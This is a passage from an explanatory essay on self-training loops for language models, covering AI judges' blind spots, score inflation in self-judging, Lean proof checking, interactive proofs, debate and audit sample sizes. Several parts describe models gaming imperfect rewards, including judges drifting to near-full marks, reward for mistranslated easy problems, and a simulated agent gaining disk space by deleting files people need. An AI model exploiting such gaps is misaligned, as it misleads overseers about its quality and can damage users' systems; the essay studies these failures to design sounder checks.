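A filter's false-positive rate can also change because the model it checks has changed. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a common way to save money, in which a cheap model (the student) answers every question, an AI judge checks the answers, and a stronger model replaces the ones the judge rejects. The developer can then train the student on the replacements, hoping the judge will reject fewer answers in the next round.

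Rajput and colleagues define the blind-spot rate as the share of the student's wrong answers that the judge accepts. This is the false-positive rate $f$ measured on one model's mistakes. They had GPT-4o-mini judge answers to grade-school mathematics problems without the answer key. The blind-spot rate was 0.12 for a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 14 billion. The rates for students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were too close to separate. A better student makes subtler errors, so the same judge misses a larger share of them. But it also makes fewer errors, so a higher blind-spot rate doesn't necessarily mean that the judge accepts more wrong answers.

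A stronger judge misses fewer errors but can also reject correct answers. On harder competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter student, the blind-spot rate fell from 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.05 with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Both judges are old by late 2026, and newer ones would presumably miss fewer of these errors. But the blind-spot rate also depends on the student, and students have improved too.

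In the next experiment, the training loop used the 7-billion-parameter student, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. According to the judge, about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong in each round. According to the answer key, the true share ranged from 14% to 32%. The true share stayed near 13% with an untrained student, so the loop was increasing the share of wrong answers that reached users.

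The judge's estimate could hardly have revealed this, because every student answer that reached users had already passed the same judge. Checking those answers again would find nothing wrong, so the judge could reject only the replacements. Any figure that depends on the judge's verdicts has the same limitation, including the share of answers the judge rejects. That share may fall because the student makes fewer mistakes, or because more of its mistakes are of a kind the judge accepts.

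### The proposed error floor

Rajput and colleagues also propose an account of a loop that does improve the student. Let $e_0$ be the student's initial error rate and $f_0$ the initial blind-spot rate. The judge rejects a share $e_0(1-f_0)$ of all answers because they are wrong, and the student trains on corrected versions of those. The other wrong answers, a share $e_0 f_0$, pass the judge and never receive a correction. If the loop eventually removes every error that the judge can detect, and the replacements are correct, the remaining error rate is

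$$e_\infty = e_0 f_0 - \gamma\, e_0(1-f_0)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how far learning from the corrections also fixes errors that the judge accepts.

Suppose a student is wrong 40% of the time and the judge misses 30% of its errors. Then 28% of all answers are wrong and rejected, and 12% are wrong and accepted. If the corrections teach the student nothing about the accepted errors, its error rate falls from 40% to 12% and stays there. The judge now accepts every remaining error, so the blind-spot rate has risen from 30% to 100% even though the judge hasn't changed. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, the floor is 6.4%. Including accepted answers in the training data raises the floor, because the student is then trained on the errors the judge missed.

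In a simulation with a simple ten-category classifier, the initial error rate was 43.8% and the judge missed 76.4% of the errors, so the formula without carry-over gives a floor of 33.4%. After eight rounds of training on corrections, the error rate among delivered answers was 24.9%. It was 29.6% when the training data also included accepted answers, and zero with a perfect judge. In both loops with the imperfect judge, the judge's estimate of the error rate was about 4.6%. Some floor was almost inevitable because, by design, the judge accepted everything in one region, so answers there never received corrections. The student still learned a good deal about that region, which is the more informative result.

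Nobody has measured this floor on real language models. Fine-tuning on the corrections damaged the students with every teacher the researchers tried, and repeated rounds eventually ruined them, so there was no improving loop in which to measure it. Those training runs used a single random seed, so the exact course of the decline might not repeat, but the difference between a reported 3% and a true 14% or more is much too large for the choice of seed to explain.

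### Stalling and unnoticed decline

If a self-training loop stops improving the model, the developer has wasted some computation but can keep the best version. The loop does more harm if it makes the model worse without anyone noticing, because the developer then replaces a better model with a worse one and sees no reason to stop.

The one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. For the model that starts at −0.4, the evaluator initially accepts 72% of the generated numbers, then 82%, 85% and 86% over the next three rounds, and finally 87%. Meanwhile, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.03 and then climbs to 0.5. Because the acceptance rate rises throughout, it can't be used to identify the round in which the model had the lowest error.

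Some declines can be detected without labels. When Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, its accuracy collapsed as the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model suddenly jumped. A developer who knew this pattern could have stopped training there. The same collapse occurred on an easier set of problems when training continued for more than two passes through the data, so early success on a dataset doesn't rule out a later collapse.

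Performance can also decline under a reward that checks correctness. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) documents models whose performance rises and then collapses during training on one fixed set of tasks. Chen and colleagues describe such runs on programming tasks, where the share of problems solved on the first attempt sometimes fell to near zero under a verifiable reward. A sound evaluator would not have prevented the collapse, but it would have made it obvious, because the reward falls along with accuracy.

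Without such an evaluator, a developer needs some answers whose correctness is known independently. A small number is enough to detect a large gap between the judge's estimated error rate and the true one. In a random sample of 100 answers from Rajput and colleagues' loop, about 14 or more would have been wrong, while the judge's estimate implied three. A slow decline takes many more answers to detect. If two rounds use different questions, reliably detecting a rise in the error rate from 14% to 16% takes roughly 5,000 labelled answers from each round.

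An automated system can use this kind of evidence too. Chen and colleagues describe one that ran four rounds of post-training on a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. It detected that some candidate models were setting records on its internal measure without improving on an external one, and it began to treat high internal scores as a warning. It could not have detected this without the external score.

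### Updating the evaluator

All of this assumes a fixed evaluator, but developers can update the evaluator between rounds. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model judged its own outputs, so training the model also changed the judge. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds, even though it received no new examples of scoring. It got better at predicting human preferences, but the rankings don't record which answers were correct.

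*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tests a more deliberate way to improve the model's judging, again without outside information. The model wrote several judgments of the same answer, acted as a "meta-judge" to pick the better judgment from each pair, and was then trained on those choices. After four rounds, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding.

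The judge's scores became inflated quite quickly. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average for a fixed model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Nothing inside the loop corrected this drift, and a judge that gives nearly every answer full marks can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last. The researchers trained the judge for only two of the four rounds.

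In the one-dimensional example, suppose the developer moves the centre of the accepted range to the model's current estimate before each round. The filter then removes equal amounts from both sides, so the average of the accepted numbers equals the old estimate and the model doesn't move, whether or not that estimate is right. This update removes the evaluator's bias, but also all its information about the true quantity. If the developer instead takes 25 new measurements of the true quantity, each with a standard deviation of 1, and centres the range on their average, the typical error of the centre is 0.2 instead of 0.5. The loop will then converge to a better value, entirely because of the new measurements.

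For a language model, the new measurements could be expert labels, the results of running a program, or documents that settle a question of fact. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, for instance, started from mathematicians' scores and improved over several rounds. An evaluator can also improve without outside facts if it makes better use of what it has already learned, as Zhou's judge did when it had to solve each problem before comparing answers. However, this does not help the judge catch errors that it would make in its own solution.

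Even a little outside information can matter. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount that changed from one version to the next shrank by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round increased it again. The experiment involved no training, so it is only suggestive for self-training.

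The benefit of outside information also depends on which answers are checked. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, checking a random 40% of answers against the truth and training on the results lowered the error floor only from 25% to 22%, because most of the checks fell on answers that the judge already handled well. Requiring four judges with independent blind spots to agree lowered it to 14%, though real judges' blind spots overlap much more. The researchers suggest checking the answers the judge is least certain about, which would use the checks more efficiently but miss the errors that the judge confidently accepts. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside information degrade, and that nobody has established how much they need.

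## What a sound evaluator would require

If a self-training loop needs evidence from outside the model, developers have to decide where to get it and how far to trust it. An evaluator's acceptance settles that an answer is correct only under demanding conditions:

1. A specification makes it definite which outputs are correct.
2. The evidence doesn't come from the model in training.
3. A limit on false positives holds even for outputs that training found because the evaluator accepts them.
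4. Developers test again when the policy changes, if the limit rests on measurement.
5. The evaluator can decline to give a verdict.

### A definite specification

Lean is a language that lets mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a small kernel to check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. This holds whether the proof came from a person or from a model trained only to get proofs accepted.

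On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with the company's model Claude. Liu reports that the proof came out as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. But a mathematician who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proof and check only the statement, which is short: every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part ½. Checking that sentence against its Lean version and the definitions it uses is manageable.

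Other theorems are harder to state formally. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a force acts on the fluid. The proof came with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, but critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. The kernel can't settle that dispute because the informal statement isn't part of its input.

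A formal statement can differ in meaning from its informal source. For example, Lean's main library defines 1/0 as 0 so that division always has a value. In ordinary mathematics no real number $x$ satisfies $1/x = 0$, but Lean accepts a one-line proof that $x = 0$ does. Researchers have trained models to score how well a formal statement matches its informal source, but Jiang and colleagues note that such scores may reduce the work of human review without establishing that the two statements mean the same thing.

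If a model in self-training translates its own problems into Lean and is rewarded for each proof, mistranslations that make a problem easy will earn the most reward. Developers can avoid this by having people write the formal statements. When Google DeepMind tested its AlphaProof system on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems and the system supplied only the proofs. The kernel's guarantee then covers everything the model contributes, but people have to write every statement, and most requests to a chatbot have no formal statement.

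### Evidence from outside the model

Having a judge commit to its own answer first, or read a proof many times, makes better use of what the model has learned but adds no outside evidence. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria for the evidence that selects training data. It should be external to the model's internal representations, follow causally from the model's actions, and be hard for the model to manipulate.

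In one proof of concept, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code to gain storage space in simulated computer networks, then trained on the attempts that succeeded. In separate test runs, the average gain rose from 5.2 gigabytes to 18.1 after one round of training and to 25.6 after twelve. Free disk space is hard to fake, but a model can also gain it by deleting files that somebody needs, and some simulated networks ended up too damaged to use. An evaluator therefore still needs a specification, even when it has outside evidence.

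An interpreter provides both for the narrow question of what a given program prints. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a training loop built on this. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote short Lua programs and predicted each one's output four times. If any prediction was wrong, the program and the interpreter's output went into a pool. After each round, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, and that copy wrote the next programs. Schröder then tested the models from four separate runs on 2,340 new programs.

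| Model | Programs trained on | Exam programs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 8.3% |
| Original, majority of four answers | – | 8.1% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| Trained once, on programs from the original model | 2,100 | 14.6% |

The interpreter supplied the right answer instead of only accepting or rejecting predictions, so the model could learn from programs it had never predicted correctly. A pass-or-fail reward would have had nothing to reinforce on those programs. In one of Schröder's earlier attempts, which rewarded the model's own correct predictions, each run gained only two to four of the exam's 889 items in the first round.

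The study's evidence that repeated rounds help is less clear. The first round produced almost no gain, so the results missed the criteria Schröder registered in advance. Training once on the same number of programs from the original model did nearly as well, and the 2.1-point difference could be chance (95% interval −0.2 to 4.6). The original model also got at least 47.3% right when it could reason before answering, so training improved its quick predictions but did not take it beyond what it could already work out by reasoning.

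### Tests and the inputs they leave out

Running a program settles what it prints for one input, whereas its correctness depends on all of them. Consider again the leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4. It is wrong for three years in every 400. A suite of 34 randomly chosen years, the average number of tests per problem in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, would pass it with probability $(397/400)^{34}$, or about 77%. In general, $n$ random tests pass a program that fails on a share $\delta$ of inputs with probability

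$$(1-\delta)^n$$

For a program that fails on 1% of inputs, 300 tests bring this below 5%.

The formula holds for any program, however training found it, if the tests are drawn at random after the program is finished. It gives no protection with a fixed suite, because training can favour programs that handle those particular inputs. Fresh tests also need correct expected outputs, perhaps from a slower, trusted program. Even then, they miss rare failures. A program that fails on one input in a million passes 300 random tests 99.97% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the input could trigger the failure deliberately. Testing is sound only when a function has few enough possible inputs to test them all.

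### Proofs that hold against a dishonest prover

Choosing the questions at random after the answer is given is also the central idea of interactive proofs, a theory from the 1980s in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a standard example. The prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ by more than the labels on their points. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the claim is true. If the claim is false, no prover can do better than guess, so the chance of passing 23 rounds is $2^{-23}$, about one in 8.4 million.

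Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply the theory to trained models. Let $F(x)$ be the correct answer to question $x$, and let $V$ be the verifier. Completeness requires that some honest prover $P^*$ can always get the correct answer accepted. Soundness requires that no prover can get a wrong answer accepted with probability above a small number $s$:

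$$\text{complete: } \exists P^*\ \forall x:\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts } F(x) \text{ from } P^*] = 1$$

$$\text{sound: } \forall P\ \forall x\ \forall y \ne F(x):\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ from } P] \le s$$

The words "for every prover" cover every policy that training could produce, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the policy changes. With this guarantee, the pass rate also implies a minimum accuracy, which the rising pass rates of Zhou's self-judging models did not. If the verifier accepts a share $\beta$ of a model's answers, at most a share $s$ of all answers can be wrong and accepted, so at least $\beta - s$ are correct.

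Amit and colleagues trained a small network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a proof consists of the multipliers −1 and 3, since −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum is right. Nobody can prove the answer 3 this way, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. An ordinary network gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time but no proof. Networks trained on accepted proofs proved 60.3% of their answers, or 96.0% if the training examples also included intermediate steps of the calculation.

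So even on easy arithmetic, a sound verifier rejects correct answers that come without a valid proof. This loss is larger on hard problems. Shu and colleagues gave ten leading models 100 tasks that required proofs in a set format, with a chance of at most $2^{-23}$ that a false proof would pass. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 62. In one set of 40 tasks, it failed eight despite finding the right method, for reasons such as mistakes in following the protocol.

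Another limitation is that someone has to design a verifier for each kind of question. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models and similar schemes rely on hand-crafted verifiers. Replacing the verifier with a language model loses the guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly. It adds that an earlier attempt to extend the theory to conversations between people and language models assumed an idealized verifier and independent rounds. Kong and colleagues' repeated readings of the same proof were far from independent.

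The available checks differ most in the worst case, when training has found the wrong output most likely to pass.

| Check | Highest chance that a wrong output passes | What "wrong" means here |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | 0, barring bugs | The proof does not establish the formal statement |
| Running a program | 0, if its output is always the same | The predicted output differs from the real one |
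| Fixed test suite | 100% | The program fails on some input outside the suite |
| 300 fresh random tests | about 5% | The program fails on at least 1% of inputs |
| 23 rounds of the network protocol | 1 in 8.4 million | The two networks are the same |
| Reward model or AI judge | no proven limit | The answer is incorrect |

### When people are part of the check

Interactive proofs need a question with an exact mathematical form. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies checks that also consult an outside source, such as a human expert or the web. Suppose an AI drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses and an expert can judge any one of them. If the contract is acceptable with up to 5% of its clauses faulty, the expert can read 59 at random and have a 95% chance of catching a draft that has more faulty clauses than that. If a single faulty clause could ruin the contract, the expert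 has to read all 1,000.

Chen, Kalai and Xi construct single-prover proofs for computations that tolerate a small share of wrong answers from the source, and for computations whose source has a certain algebraic structure. They also cite a result showing that no such proof system can cover every computation of this kind, for much the same reason that the expert must read every clause.

Debate, proposed in 2018, adds a second AI. One debater defends an answer, the other attacks it, and they narrow the dispute until a person can settle one small point. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that this assumes two equally able debaters, one of whom is truthful. Another problem is obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. The debater splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can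 quickly show that the number isn't prime, but can't say which interval contains a factor, because nobody knows an efficient way to find out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the prover's opponent an estimator. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low and says which. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judgment settles the last question. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it earns a reward proportional to the size of that error. Suppose an argument has 100 intervals and one contains a flaw that nobody can locate. The estimator can give each interval a 1% chance of being the flawed one. The prover can't find a large error in those probabilities,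 so it gains almost nothing.

The guarantee depends on how sensitive an argument is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most $\epsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. For example, a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, has $\rho = 4$. For a debate $d$ levels deep, an honest prover with a stable argument earns an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, except on a small share of questions. Against any prover, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold the average reward to

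$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that is right 60% of the time therefore earns at most about 60% of what an honest one can count on.

This is weaker than soundness for an interactive proof because it concerns average rewards, so a particular wrong answer may still win its debate. The theorem also assumes that people judge the last questions correctly, that the prover can answer all its own subclaims, and that the prover can find a stable argument. If the argument is not stable, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting it. Training must also reach an equilibrium in which neither side can do much better. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, guaranteeing that more than 95% of answers are correct requires both sides to be within about 0.00004 of their best possible reward,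 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Nobody has shown that language models satisfy these assumptions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list experiments with such models as future work. They also suggest that debaters could hand mathematical proofs to Lean, since proofs are unstable and can fail at a single step, and debate only claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

### What an audit buys

Where no proof is available, developers can measure how often an evaluator accepts a policy's wrong answers. If it accepted 1% of them, a random sample of 300 wrong answers would contain no false acceptances with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in such a sample therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the desired upper limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong answers with no false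 acceptances. One false acceptance among 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

If the policy is right 90% of the time, experts have to grade about 3,000 answers to find 300 wrong ones. Auditing a random sample of the answers the evaluator accepted often takes less grading, and it measures the error rate that matters most for training data. If 300 sampled answers are all correct, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. Either way, the graders must judge the answers independently of the evaluator and the model.

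An audit's result applies only to the policy that produced the sample. Suppose 1% of that policy's outputs are wrong but acceptable to the evaluator, and the next model learns to imitate the best of eight samples. Each sample has a 1% chance of being such an output, so their share can rise to at most 8%. The limit is 64% after a second round and exceeds 100% after a third, when it no longer rules anything out. Developers therefore have to repeat the audit after updates, and repeated audits need larger samples. To be 95% confident in all ten of a series of audits, developers need about 530 wrong answers for each one, instead of the 300 needed for a single audit.

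They also need fresh questions. Schröder's first exam used 889 programs chosen because the original model had failed them. After one round of training, the four models answered between 92 and 131 correctly, compared with 12 for the original model on a retest. On a newly drawn exam, the same models had gained only 0.4 percentage points. The gap arose mostly because a model tends to do better the next time on questions chosen for its failures. Comparing just two models can also mislead. When Schröder retrained on identical data with a different random seed, one pair of models disagreed on 144 questions and split them 87 to 57, a difference that would normally count as significant progress.

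### Declining to give a verdict

An evaluator that must accept or reject every answer will guess on the ones it can't assess. Allowing it to abstain avoids this. Some checkers already abstain in this sense. For example, when a proof assistant's kernel rejects a proof, it leaves open whether the theorem is true.

Training has to treat abstention differently from rejection. Suppose a GRPO group contains four answers. The evaluator accepts one, rejects two and can't assess the fourth, which is correct. If the abstention counts as 0, the same as a rejection, the correct answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If the developer leaves it out, the other three get advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and the unassessed answer has no direct effect on the update.

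Leaving out the answers that the evaluator can't assess also carries a risk. Training then discourages only the wrong answers that the evaluator can recognise, so the ones it can't assess may become a larger share of the errors. A rising abstention rate would be a warning sign of this.

Abstention reduces false positives only if the evaluator is unsure where it is wrong. A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers would accept 5% if it abstained on three quarters of the ones it now accepts, but it would still accept 20% if it was confident about all of them. *Trust but Verify* (2026) acknowledges that a language model verifier may miss flawed arguments or reject good ones near the limit of its competence. It therefore doesn't claim formal soundness, and examines only whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

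### Why soundness is not enough

An evaluator that rejects every answer is sound but useless for training, because learning needs some variation in reward, as *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes. A perfect evaluator has nearly the same problem on hard questions. If a policy is right once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one, and the policy learns nothing from the other groups.

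Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this for reward models. Accuracy, in their sense, is how often a reward model ranks two answers in the right order. Reward variance is how widely its scores spread over the answers that the policy is likely to give. A model can rank every pair correctly while giving nearly equal scores to all of them. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

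$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

The main experiment treated a strong reward model's scores as the truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several substitutes for those scores. One substitute moved the true scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward used for training | Pairs of the policy's answers ranked correctly | Reward variance |
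|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own answers | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| True scores | 100% | 0.26 |
| True scores, squeezed together | 100% | 0.11 |

The squeezed scores raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model could even raise it more than the true scores did. After one pass, the gain correlated at 0.83 with variance alone and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

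The advantage of the less accurate models was temporary, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell. The result also depends on the method. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. GRPO would magnify small differences in score because it divides by the spread within each group. Variance also depends on the policy, and a reward model that works well for training one policy may give nearly equal scores to another policy's answers.

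Developers can increase reward variance while keeping a sound checker by choosing problems that the policy sometimes solves or by drawing more samples. They can also split the reward into parts. *SEVA* (2026) argues that a reward with separate parts for format, evidence and the final verdict will usually vary even when correctness alone doesn't. But variation in the format score teaches the policy only about format, and if every final verdict in a group is wrong, the reward still favours the best-formatted answer.

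### Settling for a noisy signal

Given these drawbacks, there is a reasonable case for not requiring soundness. Developers could train with a learned evaluator, limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, check it now and then against outside evidence, and stop when quality peaks. Random errors do little harm as long as the evaluator favours correct answers on average, and a learned evaluator can score essays and advice that no kernel or interpreter can check. Shao and colleagues' proof-writing model solved most of its Olympiad problems after training with a verifier that nobody had shown to be sound.

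However, a safe KL limit depends on flaws the developer hasn't found, and the evaluator's own scores don't show when to stop training. Both safeguards therefore rely on the outside checks, which must be frequent enough to catch a decline and must not be ones that earlier decisions were fitted to. Schröder's loop had such a check between rounds, but it advanced any candidate with a net gain, however small, and never rejected a candidate.

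A few hundred graded answers per round can reveal a large fall in accuracy, but they provide much less outside evidence than a sound evaluator would need, since it has to be right about millions of outputs. For tasks without a checker, grading a sample each round is probably the best approach available, and the evaluator is better described as a noisy signal than as an oracle.

Developers who train a model with a noisy evaluator give up assurance about any single answer. Amit and colleagues make this point about accuracy in general, noting that a high average doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is correct. Suppose a medical model trained this way states the right dose 99% of the time, and an audit confirms the figure. A pharmacist using the model would still have to look up each dose, because the audit doesn't show which of its new answers are wrong.
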